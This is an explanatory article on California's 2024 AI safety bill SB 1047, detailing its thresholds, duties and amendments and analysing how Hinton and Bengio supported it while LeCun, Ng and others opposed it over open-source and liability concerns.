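# How Hinton, Bengio and LeCun split over California's SB 1047

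## What SB 1047 would have required, and who the three researchers are

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California AI safety bill written by State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco. It would have required companies that train the largest AI models to take precautions against a few extreme harms, including biological attacks and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

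The bill also split three of the best-known researchers in the field, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep neural networks, the technique behind systems such as ChatGPT. In 2024, LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, one of the few companies that could afford to train a model the bill would cover. Bengio led Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Hinton had left Google in May 2023, and he won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, just after the veto.

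In May 2023, Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, that called for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun did not sign it. The nonprofit's political arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, later became one of SB 1047's three sponsors, so readers could easily mistake the bill for an attempt to turn the statement into law.

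SB 1047 dealt with catastrophic risks, which are risks of very large harm far short of extinction, such as thousands of deaths or a ruined power grid. Existential risks include human extinction and other disasters from which humanity could never recover. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), does not contain the word "extinction", and its opening findings cite weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. But people working on the bill did not always distinguish between the two kinds of risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, recommended the bill as a framework for oversight in the face of possible human extinction, borrowing the phrase from an open letter by current and former AI company employees.

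### Which models the bill covered

The bill would have covered a new model if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that much computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described such models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

A person or company could also become a developer under the bill by fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further to change or add to what it does. To count, the fine-tuning had to both use at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Short summaries often give only the dollar figure, which makes the bill look broader than it was.

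A startup that spent $2 million fine-tuning a covered model would have fallen below the bill's $10 million threshold, so it would not have counted as a developer or had any obligations under the bill.

A company that spends $12 million meets the spending threshold, but to count as a developer it must also use at least 3 × 10^25 operations. If a dollar buys 10^18 operations, the price at which a run of 10^26 operations costs exactly $100 million, then $12 million buys 1.2 × 10^25, less than half the required amount. The company becomes a developer only if a dollar buys at least 2.5 × 10^18 operations, and it then takes on all the duties of a company that trained a covered model from scratch.

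The original developer would have had to describe in its safety plan how its tests dealt with later modification of the model, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. This duty became a main point of contention over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter.

The bill also regulated "covered model derivatives", meaning copies and modified versions, but its definition of a fine-tuned derivative included the $10 million floor too. Under the literal text, the startup's $2 million version is neither a covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative of one. That looks like a drafting mistake, and a court might have interpreted the bill to avoid this result, since the bill required courts to construe it liberally.

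### What counted as critical harm

Most of the bill's duties depended on its definition of "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, if the model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them. The same thresholds applied when a model acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. The definition also included other grave harms "of comparable severity", which critics could fairly cite when they called the bill vague.

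The bill did not count harm from information a model provided if an ordinary person could reasonably find that information elsewhere. It also excluded harm from a larger piece of software to which the model had contributed nothing material. Deepfakes and discrimination were outside the bill's scope. Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that Wiener said other bills in the legislature dealt with those.

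### What a developer had to do

Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-funded hackers, and be able to shut it down promptly. "Full shutdown" meant stopping the training run, the model and its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them. Developers would not have had to shut down copies on strangers' computers.

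The bill would also have required the developer to write a safety and security protocol before training, describing the protections, the testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. Senior staff would have been responsible for carrying it out. The developer would have had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect trade secrets, confidential information and public safety, and the attorney general could have requested the full version.

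Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. The developer would also have had to put safeguards in place and take reasonable care that people could trace the model's actions to that model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model, and could have used it internally only for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

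The bill would have held developers to "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, which means the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of rivals with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was decisive. A developer with good precautions could therefore have suffered a disaster without breaking the law, but it could not have known for certain in advance that a court would find them good.

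From 1 January 2026, SB 1047 would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. A chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the attorney general.

The bill would have protected employees who took concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. It would have given the same protection to contractors and to unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. An employee of a covered developer could have reported a dangerous model even if the model was too small for the bill's other rules and the employer had broken no law. Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who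 complained.

The attorney general would have enforced these requirements through civil suits. Fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and then $30 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. These fines would have applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. In a July letter that Goldman quoted, Wiener had written that the state could sue only if a developer neglected safety "and if a catastrophe then occurs." But under the final text, an imminent threat was enough for a fine, and the attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction or damages.

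Other parts of the bill drew less attention. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations and guidance. The bill also included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, which depended on money from a future budget.

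### From introduction to the governor's desk

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Assembly committees approved it on 18 June and 2 July. Legislators amended the text ten times in all.

The most important amendments came on 15 August, when the bill cleared the Assembly Appropriations Committee. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, goes through them point by point. Calvin, then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was not neutral, but the main changes he describes appear in the final text.

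| | Before 15 August | After |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Compliance paper | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement, with no new criminal liability |
| State oversight | New Frontier Model Division, five-member board | Existing Government Operations Agency, nine-member board |
| Fine-tuning test | Number of operations only | Number of operations and a $10 million floor |
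| Fines | Possible without harm | Only for harm or imminent threat |
| Safety protocol | Sent to the new division | Published with redactions |

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill while improving its chances in the Assembly. On the whole the changes did weaken it, but they also added two demands on companies. Companies would have to publish their protocols, and the exception for public information now covered only what an ordinary person could find. Before, a developer might have pointed to obscure virology papers that only a specialist could put together.

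The new dollar floor for fine-tuning helped small firms less at first than it seemed to. At 10^18 operations per dollar, the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million to reach, so a startup with $2 million was already far below it. The floor guaranteed that the startup would stay exempt later, even if computing became much cheaper. The Government Operations Agency would revise the operation counts every year from 2027, but it had no power to change the dollar amounts.

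All three researchers had taken sides before these changes. By 15 July, when Goldman surveyed the fight, Hinton and Bengio supported the bill and LeCun was among its critics. Hinton and Bengio's letter of support is dated 7 August, eight days before the amendments. The version they backed and LeCun attacked still included the perjury penalty and the new state division.

Neither Hinton nor Bengio withdrew his support after the bill was amended. When the Assembly passed it, Senator Scott Wiener's office issued a release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, that quoted Hinton's praise for the bill's "very sensible approach" and cited an op-ed by Bengio in *Fortune*, published "today". The next day's release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, repeated both passages, including the word "today". The releases show that the campaign was still using both men's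 names after the amendments, but not when either man first made his remarks. An early objection from LeCun may have been fair to the July bill but no longer fair to the version Newsom received.

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), which lists every member by name. Wiener's office gave the count as 49–15, and Ghaffary (2024), reporting the same evening, gave it as 41–9. The lowest figure may be a count from before the roll closed, since 41 is the bare majority in a chamber of 80. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments on 29 August, by 30 votes to 9 according to FastDemocracy's legislative history and 29–9 according to Wiener's office.

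The bill reached Newsom at 3 p.m. on 9 September. He had until the end of the month to sign or veto it.

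## Why Hinton and Bengio supported the bill

Hinton and Bengio backed SB 1047 from the start. When Wiener announced it in February 2024, his office's release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, included statements from both men. Bengio called the bill "a practical approach" and a major step toward the requirements he had been recommending to legislators. Hinton said that when he was training the first version of the algorithms behind ChatGPT forty years earlier, nobody, including him, would have predicted how far AI would get. He hoped AI would save lives through science and medicine, but he thought it "critical that we have legislation with real teeth". He said California was a natural place to start because the technology had taken off there.

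Wiener's office kept using Hinton's statement for months and reprinted it in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. So Hinton's best-known words on SB 1047 are about its first version. Later amendments removed some of the bill's tougher provisions, such as the perjury penalty, and added others. In June, for example, an Assembly committee required outside audits, which had been optional.

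### The letter of 7 August

Hinton and Bengio made their fullest case for the bill in the *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), addressed to Newsom and the leaders of the state Senate and Assembly. Their co-signers were Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licenses, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI.

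The four professors warned that people could misuse AI to attack critical infrastructure, develop dangerous weapons or cause "other forms of catastrophic harm". They thought autonomous agents, meaning AI systems that take significant actions without human direction, would increase these risks. They did not mention extinction, although Hinton and Bengio had signed the one-sentence statement about it a year earlier. Wiener made the same distinction four days later, in a reply to Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman who had complained that the bill addressed "hypothetical existential risks". His *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) described the harms as "catastrophic (though not necessarily existential)".

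The professors offered little evidence that any of this was close. They admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, and relied on their standing as "some of the experts who understand these systems most". They saw "a real possibility" that some catastrophic risks would emerge within "years, rather than decades", and predicted that rejecting the bill would look like a worse mistake within a year. Wiener gave Lofgren more evidence. He cited Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who expected advanced models to soon be able to create new pathogens, and pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their own models.

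Some investors had dismissed the dangers as science fiction. The professors answered that, if so, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them. Their argument holds for damages, since a company would never pay them for a disaster that never came, but the company would still have to pay for the tests, the written safety plan and the yearly audit. A stronger reply would have been that these costs were small for a company spending more than $100 million to train one model.

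### Was the bill as light as they said?

Bengio and colleagues called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Companies would have assessed their own risks and would not have needed a license from a government agency to train or release a model. The bill also did not impose strict liability, which would have made a developer pay for a catastrophe no matter how careful it had been.

SB 1047 fits badly with the professors' own comparisons. They cited aircraft and medicines as products that industry and government had made safe together, and Boeing as an example of what happens when regulators let a manufacturer regulate itself. But federal agencies approve aircraft designs and new drugs before anyone can sell them, and SB 1047 required no such approval. The Boeing example is an argument for a stricter bill. The professors also complained that potentially catastrophic AI systems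 faced fewer regulations than "sandwich shops or hairdressers", but California licenses hairdressers, and SB 1047 would not have required AI developers to get licenses. Calling the bill a "first step" makes their position consistent, but it also gave opponents a reason to worry about later regulation.

Bengio ran into the same difficulty a week later in a *Fortune* article, *Yoshua Bengio: California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024). He praised the bill for relying on developers' "self-assessments of risk", and in the next paragraph wrote that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework". Whether the two statements are consistent depends on who would have checked the developers' assessments.

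Under the bill's final text, one check was an outside auditor, who would have examined the developer's compliance, listed any violations, and assessed whether the senior staff responsible for safety had real power. The state would have written binding rules for auditors, and the attorney general could have read the full report. But the developer would have hired the auditor, and the bill didn't require the auditor to test separately whether the model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon.

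In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a stricter version of the bill, which from 2028 would have required developers to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The final bill moved the first audits up to 2026 but dropped the certificate, so a company could release a model before it was audited.

The courts would have been another check. If the attorney general sued, a judge or jury would have decided whether the developer had taken reasonable care, whatever the company had concluded about its own model. That would have given companies a reason to assess their models honestly, but lawsuits usually come late. The court would also have considered, among other factors, how a developer's safety plan compared with those of its rivals. Only a handful of companies could train models this large, so if they all tested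 badly, a court might have seen bad testing as normal.

The professors "strongly" endorsed the bill's whistleblower protections, citing employees' accounts of "reckless" development at some companies. These protections matter more when companies assess themselves, because an employee may be the only person who knows that a company has ignored a worrying test result. So Bengio was right that SB 1047 put outside checks on self-assessment, although nobody outside the company had to agree that a model was safe before its release.

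### Innovation, and the threat to leave California

Opponents said the bill would slow innovation and drive startups out of the state. Bengio and colleagues replied that it covered only models costing over $100 million to train, and that large developers had already promised to do much of what it required, in commitments to the White House and at an international AI summit in Seoul. Bengio said a law was still needed because legal duties would "level the competitive playing field", so that a careful company would not lose ground to a careless one. He also told TIME that he did not expect companies competing for profit and market share to deal with the risks unless rules made them.

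The bill would have applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters, so a company could not escape it by moving its offices to Texas. The professors thought it "absurd" to expect large companies to abandon the world's fifth-largest economy. Wiener added that people had wrongly predicted the same thing about California's data privacy law. These are good answers to the threat of moving, but weaker ones to the possibility that a company might keep one model out of California, which would cost far less than leaving.

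The professors also said SB 1047 was "less restrictive than similar AI regulations in Europe and China", without explaining how. They were right about the scope of Europe's rules. The EU's AI Act, which had come into force six days before the letter, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, and the EU has no $100 million floor. The Act also regulates AI in areas SB 1047 did not cover, such as hiring and credit. But for the largest models, SB 1047 would have required some things the Act does not, including a yearly outside audit and the ability to shut the model down.

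China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. That is a stricter condition for release than anything in SB 1047, but it has a lot to do with political control of content, so it is a poor comparison for a bill about weapons and cyberattacks. The professors' claim holds if "restrictive" means how much AI a law covers and whether the state can block a release, but it does not hold for every duty the laws impose.

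### Why a state should act

All four professors would have preferred a federal law. But they wrote that Congress was gridlocked and that the Supreme Court had just weakened federal agencies by ending *Chevron* deference, the doctrine that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. They saw President Biden's executive order on AI as a good start, but limited without new legislation. The order might also not last, since TIME noted that Republicans had promised to reverse it if they won in November. California had gone first on green energy and consumer privacy, and the professors wanted it to go first on AI too.

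OpenAI disagreed. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign policy think tank, the company argued that risks such as the spread of biological and nuclear weapons were national security matters better suited to federal action. The professors did not answer this. Gridlock in Washington is a reason for California not to wait, but the state would still lack access to intelligence about weapons programs. The bill partly addressed the problem by requiring developers to consider guidance from the federal government's AI Safety Institute, and it would not have applied where federal law preempted it.

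### Bengio's reply to Fei-Fei Li

Bengio wrote his *Fortune* article to answer Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticized the bill there nine days earlier in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill...* (2024). TIME reported that Li's new $1 billion startup had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was campaigning against the bill.

Li's first objection was that SB 1047 would hold the original developer liable when someone else misused its model, although no developer can predict every use. A coalition of opponents similarly complained in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Bengio replied only in general terms, comparing AI with cars, electrical appliances and buildings, which all have safety rules. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent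 critic of AI companies, replied more directly in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill did not require developers to predict every use, only to put reasonable safeguards in place against a short list of severe harms. The August amendments further reduced developers' risk of liability. Calvin explained that if an attacker could have built a dangerous model just as easily from scratch, the original developer would not be responsible.

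Li also warned that a mandatory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, since programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone could delete. Bengio answered that the bill required developers to be able to shut down only the models under their own control, and the final text supports this. In a smaller exception that neither of them discussed, a company renting out a large computing cluster would have had to be able to shut off any customer using enough computing to train a covered model. That requirement would not have affected a student running a downloaded model on a university computer.

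Bengio did not answer two of Li's objections. One was that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes, and the other concerned its effect on universities. Li conceded that academic models fell below the threshold but feared that better-funded ones might cross it someday, which seems unlikely at $100 million a model. Her more serious worry was that companies might stop releasing the open-weight models that students and researchers depend on.

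Bengio was blunter about open release than the joint letter was. He called himself "a lifelong supporter of open source" but said it was not "an end in itself". He gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms of use prohibited this, but he wrote that after the release "we can never go back". SB 1047 would not have covered that harm, but the example shows why open release is hard to undo. He wrote that compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024.

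Although Bengio called the bill light, he and its opponents both expected it to make the most powerful models harder to release openly. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* said the bill would not ban any existing open model but amounted to "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today’s frontier". Bengio thought such releases should be harder, and wanted a democratic process to weigh the risks and benefits so that the decision did not fall to "whichever AI company is most reckless or overconfident".

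The June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection raised a problem that Bengio did not address. Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible for modified versions of a model until someone fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing needed to train a covered model. But fine-tuning can change a model's behavior with far less computing. The committee cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models learn from). It also cited OpenAI's guidance that about 50 to 100 examples were enough to start changing a model's behavior. Those examples amount to roughly 200,000 tokens, or one for every 65 million in the leaked figure for GPT-4. The committee questioned whether a developer could guarantee safety across such a range of fine-tuning, writing, "It is not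 clear that this is possible."

The final bill required reasonable care instead of a guarantee, which is an easier standard for developers of open models to meet. But if a stranger can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, a court might decide that reasonable care meant not publishing the weights. The bill would then have stopped the release of a sufficiently dangerous open model, as Bengio wanted and Li feared.

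### Startups that build on larger models

The $100 million threshold protected startups from the bill's own duties. The bill also voided any contract that tried to shift a developer's liability onto its customers, so a large company could not have used its terms of service to make a startup pay.

However, the threshold could not protect startups from their suppliers' decisions. In August the Los Angeles Times reported that people had downloaded Meta's open-weight Llama 3 about 20 million times since April. If Meta had decided that publishing a later model was too risky under SB 1047, startups relying on Llama would have had to stay with older versions or pay for access to a closed model. The bill's ban on shifting liability to others might even have made Meta more cautious.

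According to the Carnegie Endowment, Wiener thought the bill would encourage the original developers to do safety work without unduly burdening the people who built on their models. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the August changes were "more about optics than substance". Neither man could know how Meta would react. The professors were right that few startups would ever face the bill's requirements, but Bengio overstated the case when he wrote that the threshold "ensures" the bill would not hamper innovation at smaller companies.

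### Wiener's office and the employees' letter

*Fortune* published Bengio's article on the morning of 15 August, the day the bill was heading for its most important amendments. He wrote that he was "hopeful that, with additional key amendments," the legislature could meet some of the industry's main concerns. He may have known the amendments were coming. A note at the end of the article disclosed that Wiener's office had "facilitated" it, without saying how. The opinions were still Bengio's, since they match what he had said in February and in the joint letter. But the article was also part of the campaign for the bill rather than a spontaneous exchange between two scientists.

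Hinton endorsed the bill again in a statement that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published on 9 September, the day the bill reached Newsom. They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as easier access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for these risks. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) listed Hinton among the signatories, along with Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman AI, and Rob Keele, head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI.

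The signers were a small fraction of the staff at these companies, and OpenAI opposed the bill. But some of them came from the companies that would have had to run the tests, so their view that testing was feasible is some evidence that it was. Hinton's February statement and the August letter both came before the final amendments, so his September signature is the clearest evidence that he supported the version sent to Newsom.

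## Why LeCun opposed the bill, and how both sides claimed to speak for scientists

LeCun fought SB 1047 mostly in short posts on X, which are angrier and less detailed than Hinton and Bengio's letter. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), an article that strongly favored the bill, reports that in June 2024 he asked whether it would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". In another post that Lovely quoted, LeCun wrote that "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die", and said that neither AI startups nor academic research on large models could exist without open-source AI.

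On 1 July LeCun attacked an "apocalyptic cult guru" who he said was posing as the director of an academic think tank. Benzinga's *Meta, Google Slam California's AI Safety Bill* took this to mean the bill's author, state senator Wiener, but the post referred to a video of Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety and fits the description much better.

On 12 July LeCun praised an "excellent argument" by Andrew Ng, the founder of the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, against a bill that "would essentially kill open source AI". Hetzner (2024) reproduced the post in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*. LeCun also wrote that efforts to regulate AI research and development rested on an "illusion" of existential risk, spread by "a handful of delusional think tanks". The line appears under the headline of The Stack's *California pushes forward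 with AI regulations targeting Big Tech*. On 11 September, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, LeCun wrote that many of its supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do.

LeCun's claim that dangerous AI is a long way off is in tension with his warning about open source. If the danger is distant, a company that publishes its model has little to fear from a law about mass casualties and attacks that cause $500 million in damage. His warning therefore holds only if the threat of liability would scare companies even when their models were fairly safe.

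Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* (July 2024) predicted that Meta might stop publishing the weights of models above the bill's threshold. Meta could not prevent strangers from removing a published model's safeguards, and big companies' lawyers tend to be cautious when one reading of a law would cost millions.

### Existential risk and the bill's sponsors

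LeCun had a point about where the bill came from. The Center for AI Safety "played a critical role in formulating the Bill", according to The Irish Times' *Will California pass an AI law that is dividing Silicon Valley?* (2024). Understanding AI reported that Hendrycks saw an 80 percent chance of powerful AI posing an existential risk in the coming years, and argued that strict rules made sense if he was right but looked like overkill if he was wrong.

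But the bill's duties concerned harms far short of extinction, so they did not depend on Hendrycks being right. Wiener told the Financial Times that he was worried about attacks on the electric grid and the banking system, and about chemical and biological weapons. Someone who thinks human extinction by AI is nonsense could still want a company to check whether its model helps people make a nerve agent. To defeat the bill on these grounds, LeCun needed to show that the smaller catastrophes were also unlikely, or that the precautions were too burdensome. His September post at least tried to show that they were unlikely.

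### Ng's electric motor

Ng gave LeCun's side its clearest principle, that governments should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. Ng's *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024) defines a technology as a tool with many possible uses, and an application as a particular use of it. An electric motor is a technology that can be used in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng wrote that if motor makers had to pay whenever someone used a motor to do harm, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful, leaving us with fewer bombs but also no blenders. He credited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor with the point that safety is a property of applications and can't be determined from the model alone.

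SB 1047 did sort models by how much computing they used, whatever their purpose. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, similarly complained in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* that the safeguards "seem like overkill" for an AI designed to write poetry.

The motor analogy is weak because a general-purpose model is hard to divide into applications in advance. The same model may write poems for one customer and attack code for another. Laws already forbid the worst applications, such as releasing a pathogen or wrecking a power station, but terrorists ignore them, so the developer may be the last law-abiding party able to prevent the harm. The motor maker in Ng's analogy also faces a harsher rule than the one in SB 1047. To hold a developer liable for someone's misuse of its model, the final bill required the state to show that the developer had failed to take reasonable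 care.

Ng and Bengio agreed that developers can't fully control an open model after releasing it. Ng wrote that there was "no known defense" against fine-tuning that strips the safety training from an open model, and that determined users could get around the safeguards of closed models too. He concluded that the bill required developers to do the impossible. Bengio accepted that nobody can recall an open model, and concluded that companies should have to be more careful before publishing the most powerful ones.

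Ng's second letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), criticized the wording of the bill. This may be the argument that LeCun praised on 12 July. The August amendments dealt with several of Ng's complaints. They removed the perjury penalty and the new state division, and added a minimum dollar amount so that small teams would not become developers under the bill by fine-tuning a model. But a developer still had to describe "the nature and magnitude" of the critical harms its model might reasonably cause, and Ng said leading researchers disagreed about this. A jury might also still decide, years after a release, that precautions the developer had sincerely thought reasonable were not.

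LeCun wanted the law to leave research and development alone, and he was right that the bill would have regulated them. Companies would have had to secure a covered model and write its safety plan before training began, when the model had no applications. But the research it covered was the training of models at a cost above $100 million, so a university lab would not have had to meet these requirements.

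### A stranger alters a $150 million model

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing to train a covered model, tests it, and publishes the weights. A stranger downloads them, removes the safeguards, and follows the altered model's precise instructions to attack a power grid, causing $600 million in damage.

The company's safety plan, tests and safeguards would have had to cover altered versions of the model as well as the original, and the company could not have published the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The tests would have had to account for outsiders removing the safeguards, because doing so is cheap. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reported that it took under $2.50 and 45 minutes of work for the leading open models of the time.

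The stranger has committed a crime but owes nothing under SB 1047, having spent far too little to count as a developer. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, concludes in his close reading, *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), that the company would normally remain responsible for the altered model. The company's lawyers could dispute this, because the bill's odd definition of a derivative seems to leave out cheap fine-tuning. The attorney general could answer that the original model "materially enabled" the attack, since the altered version could not exist without it.

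The California Legislature's final text would not have required the company to shut down the stranger's copy, because the company did not control it. The earlier wording was less clear. Brookings points out that an amendment of 20 June limited the duty to *derivatives* under the developer's control but still applied it to "a covered model" without saying whose. Wiener told two investment firms on 1 July, in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), that the amendment had made the exception "crystal clear", but some ambiguity remained until legislators fixed the wording in August.

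LeCun's side had some reason to worry about the shutdown rule in July but almost none by September. The exception does not help the owners of the power grid. Mowshowitz, who thought the rule was lenient on open models, warned that a dangerous one would be impossible to shut down when necessary.

The company would have to pay only if the attorney general proved a violation, such as careless testing or a release that no reasonable company would have made, and the harm resulted from the company's own conduct. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage anyway. If so, the company would probably not have to pay. But under the bill's exception for publicly available information, the company could not point to instructions available only from a competitor's covered model, because the exception counted only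 other kinds of source.

If the company lost, the fine for a first violation could reach $15 million, 10 percent of its computing costs. The state could also ask for damages, which would worry a cautious lawyer more, because an award covering the full $600 million would be 40 times the fine.

Supporters replied that the company already faced this danger, because anyone who carelessly causes harm can be sued for negligence. Brookings argued that the bill would affect open releases only where existing law did not already require the same care. This reply is fair, but it understates what the bill added. Under ordinary negligence law, a court might decide that the stranger's crime broke the link between the company's carelessness and the damage. SB 1047 expressly covered harms that a model "materially enabled", gave the attorney general a clear right to sue, and required a written safety plan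 that could be used against the company.

The hardest question is still whether publishing the weights could count as reasonable care. Brookings thought a jury might say no if the model had dangerous capabilities. Understanding AI, writing about the stricter July text, asked whether Meta could defend itself by showing that its model had prevented more cyberattacks than it enabled. The later change to reasonable care helped that defense, because courts applying the standard can weigh benefits against risks, but Meta could not be sure a jury would do so after a disaster.

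The bill would not have affected the open models of 2024. According to Understanding AI, Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released that July, which is 38 percent of the bill's threshold. The article predicted a market with stronger closed models and much weaker open ones, which would have hurt many startups. That is more believable than LeCun's prediction that startups would "just die". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who supported the bill, told Lovely that the predicted damage to AI progress would never appear.

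### Lessig's circuit breakers

Lessig (2024), in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, went further and argued that SB 1047 would help open models. He was answering members of Congress who had opposed the bill with much the same case about open source as LeCun's. Lessig compared the shutdown requirement to a rule that electrical grids must have circuit breakers, which doesn't stop anyone from making toasters. He wrote that a startup building on an unreasonably dangerous model might itself face lawsuits, so the ability to stop the model in an emergency should make it more attractive to build on.

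The circuit breaker can protect a startup that uses a model running on the developer's servers, but not one that has downloaded the weights, because the developer can't shut down that copy and the bill did not require it to. Lessig relied on this exception a few lines earlier to show that developers could not shut down other people's products.

The testing rules would have given Lessig a better argument. Under the bill, a startup choosing an open model could have read the developer's published safety plan and an auditor's report, which is more than most open developers offered. Lessig was wrong to claim that nothing in the bill would "restrict access" to open models, since it forbade the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. His real answer to LeCun is that no industry should be free to release such a product, and that argument holds whether or not the bill is good for open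 source.

### Who spoke for AI scientists?

Senator Scott Wiener's office used Hinton and Bengio's reputations from the first day. In its February release, the office introduced them as "the two most highly cited machine learning researchers in the world" and winners of the Turing Award, without mentioning that LeCun had shared the prize. Elsewhere in the release, it said that the "three most cited" researchers of all time had warned of severe consequences if society failed to take precautions, but it did not name the third. Readers who knew that three men had won the award together could easily have assumed that the third was LeCun. In his letter of 1 July, Wiener called Bengio and Hinton "the godfathers of AI", again without mentioning LeCun, who shared that title but disagreed with them.

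LeCun responded that Fei-Fei Li agreed with the "overwhelming majority of AI scientists". Bengio (2024) had been more careful in his reply to Li, claiming only that "many experts in the field" thought the bill a bare minimum. That was true, but many experts also opposed the bill.

No survey of AI researchers measured opinion on SB 1047 in a way that could settle LeCun's claim. The February release cited a survey in which 70 percent of researchers wanted safety to have more priority and 73 percent had substantial or extreme concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. Those figures match a late 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most of the researchers invited did not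 reply, so the true shares could differ. Still, the answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that an overwhelming majority considered the risk an illusion. They don't show support for SB 1047 either, because a researcher can worry about AI and dislike a particular bill.

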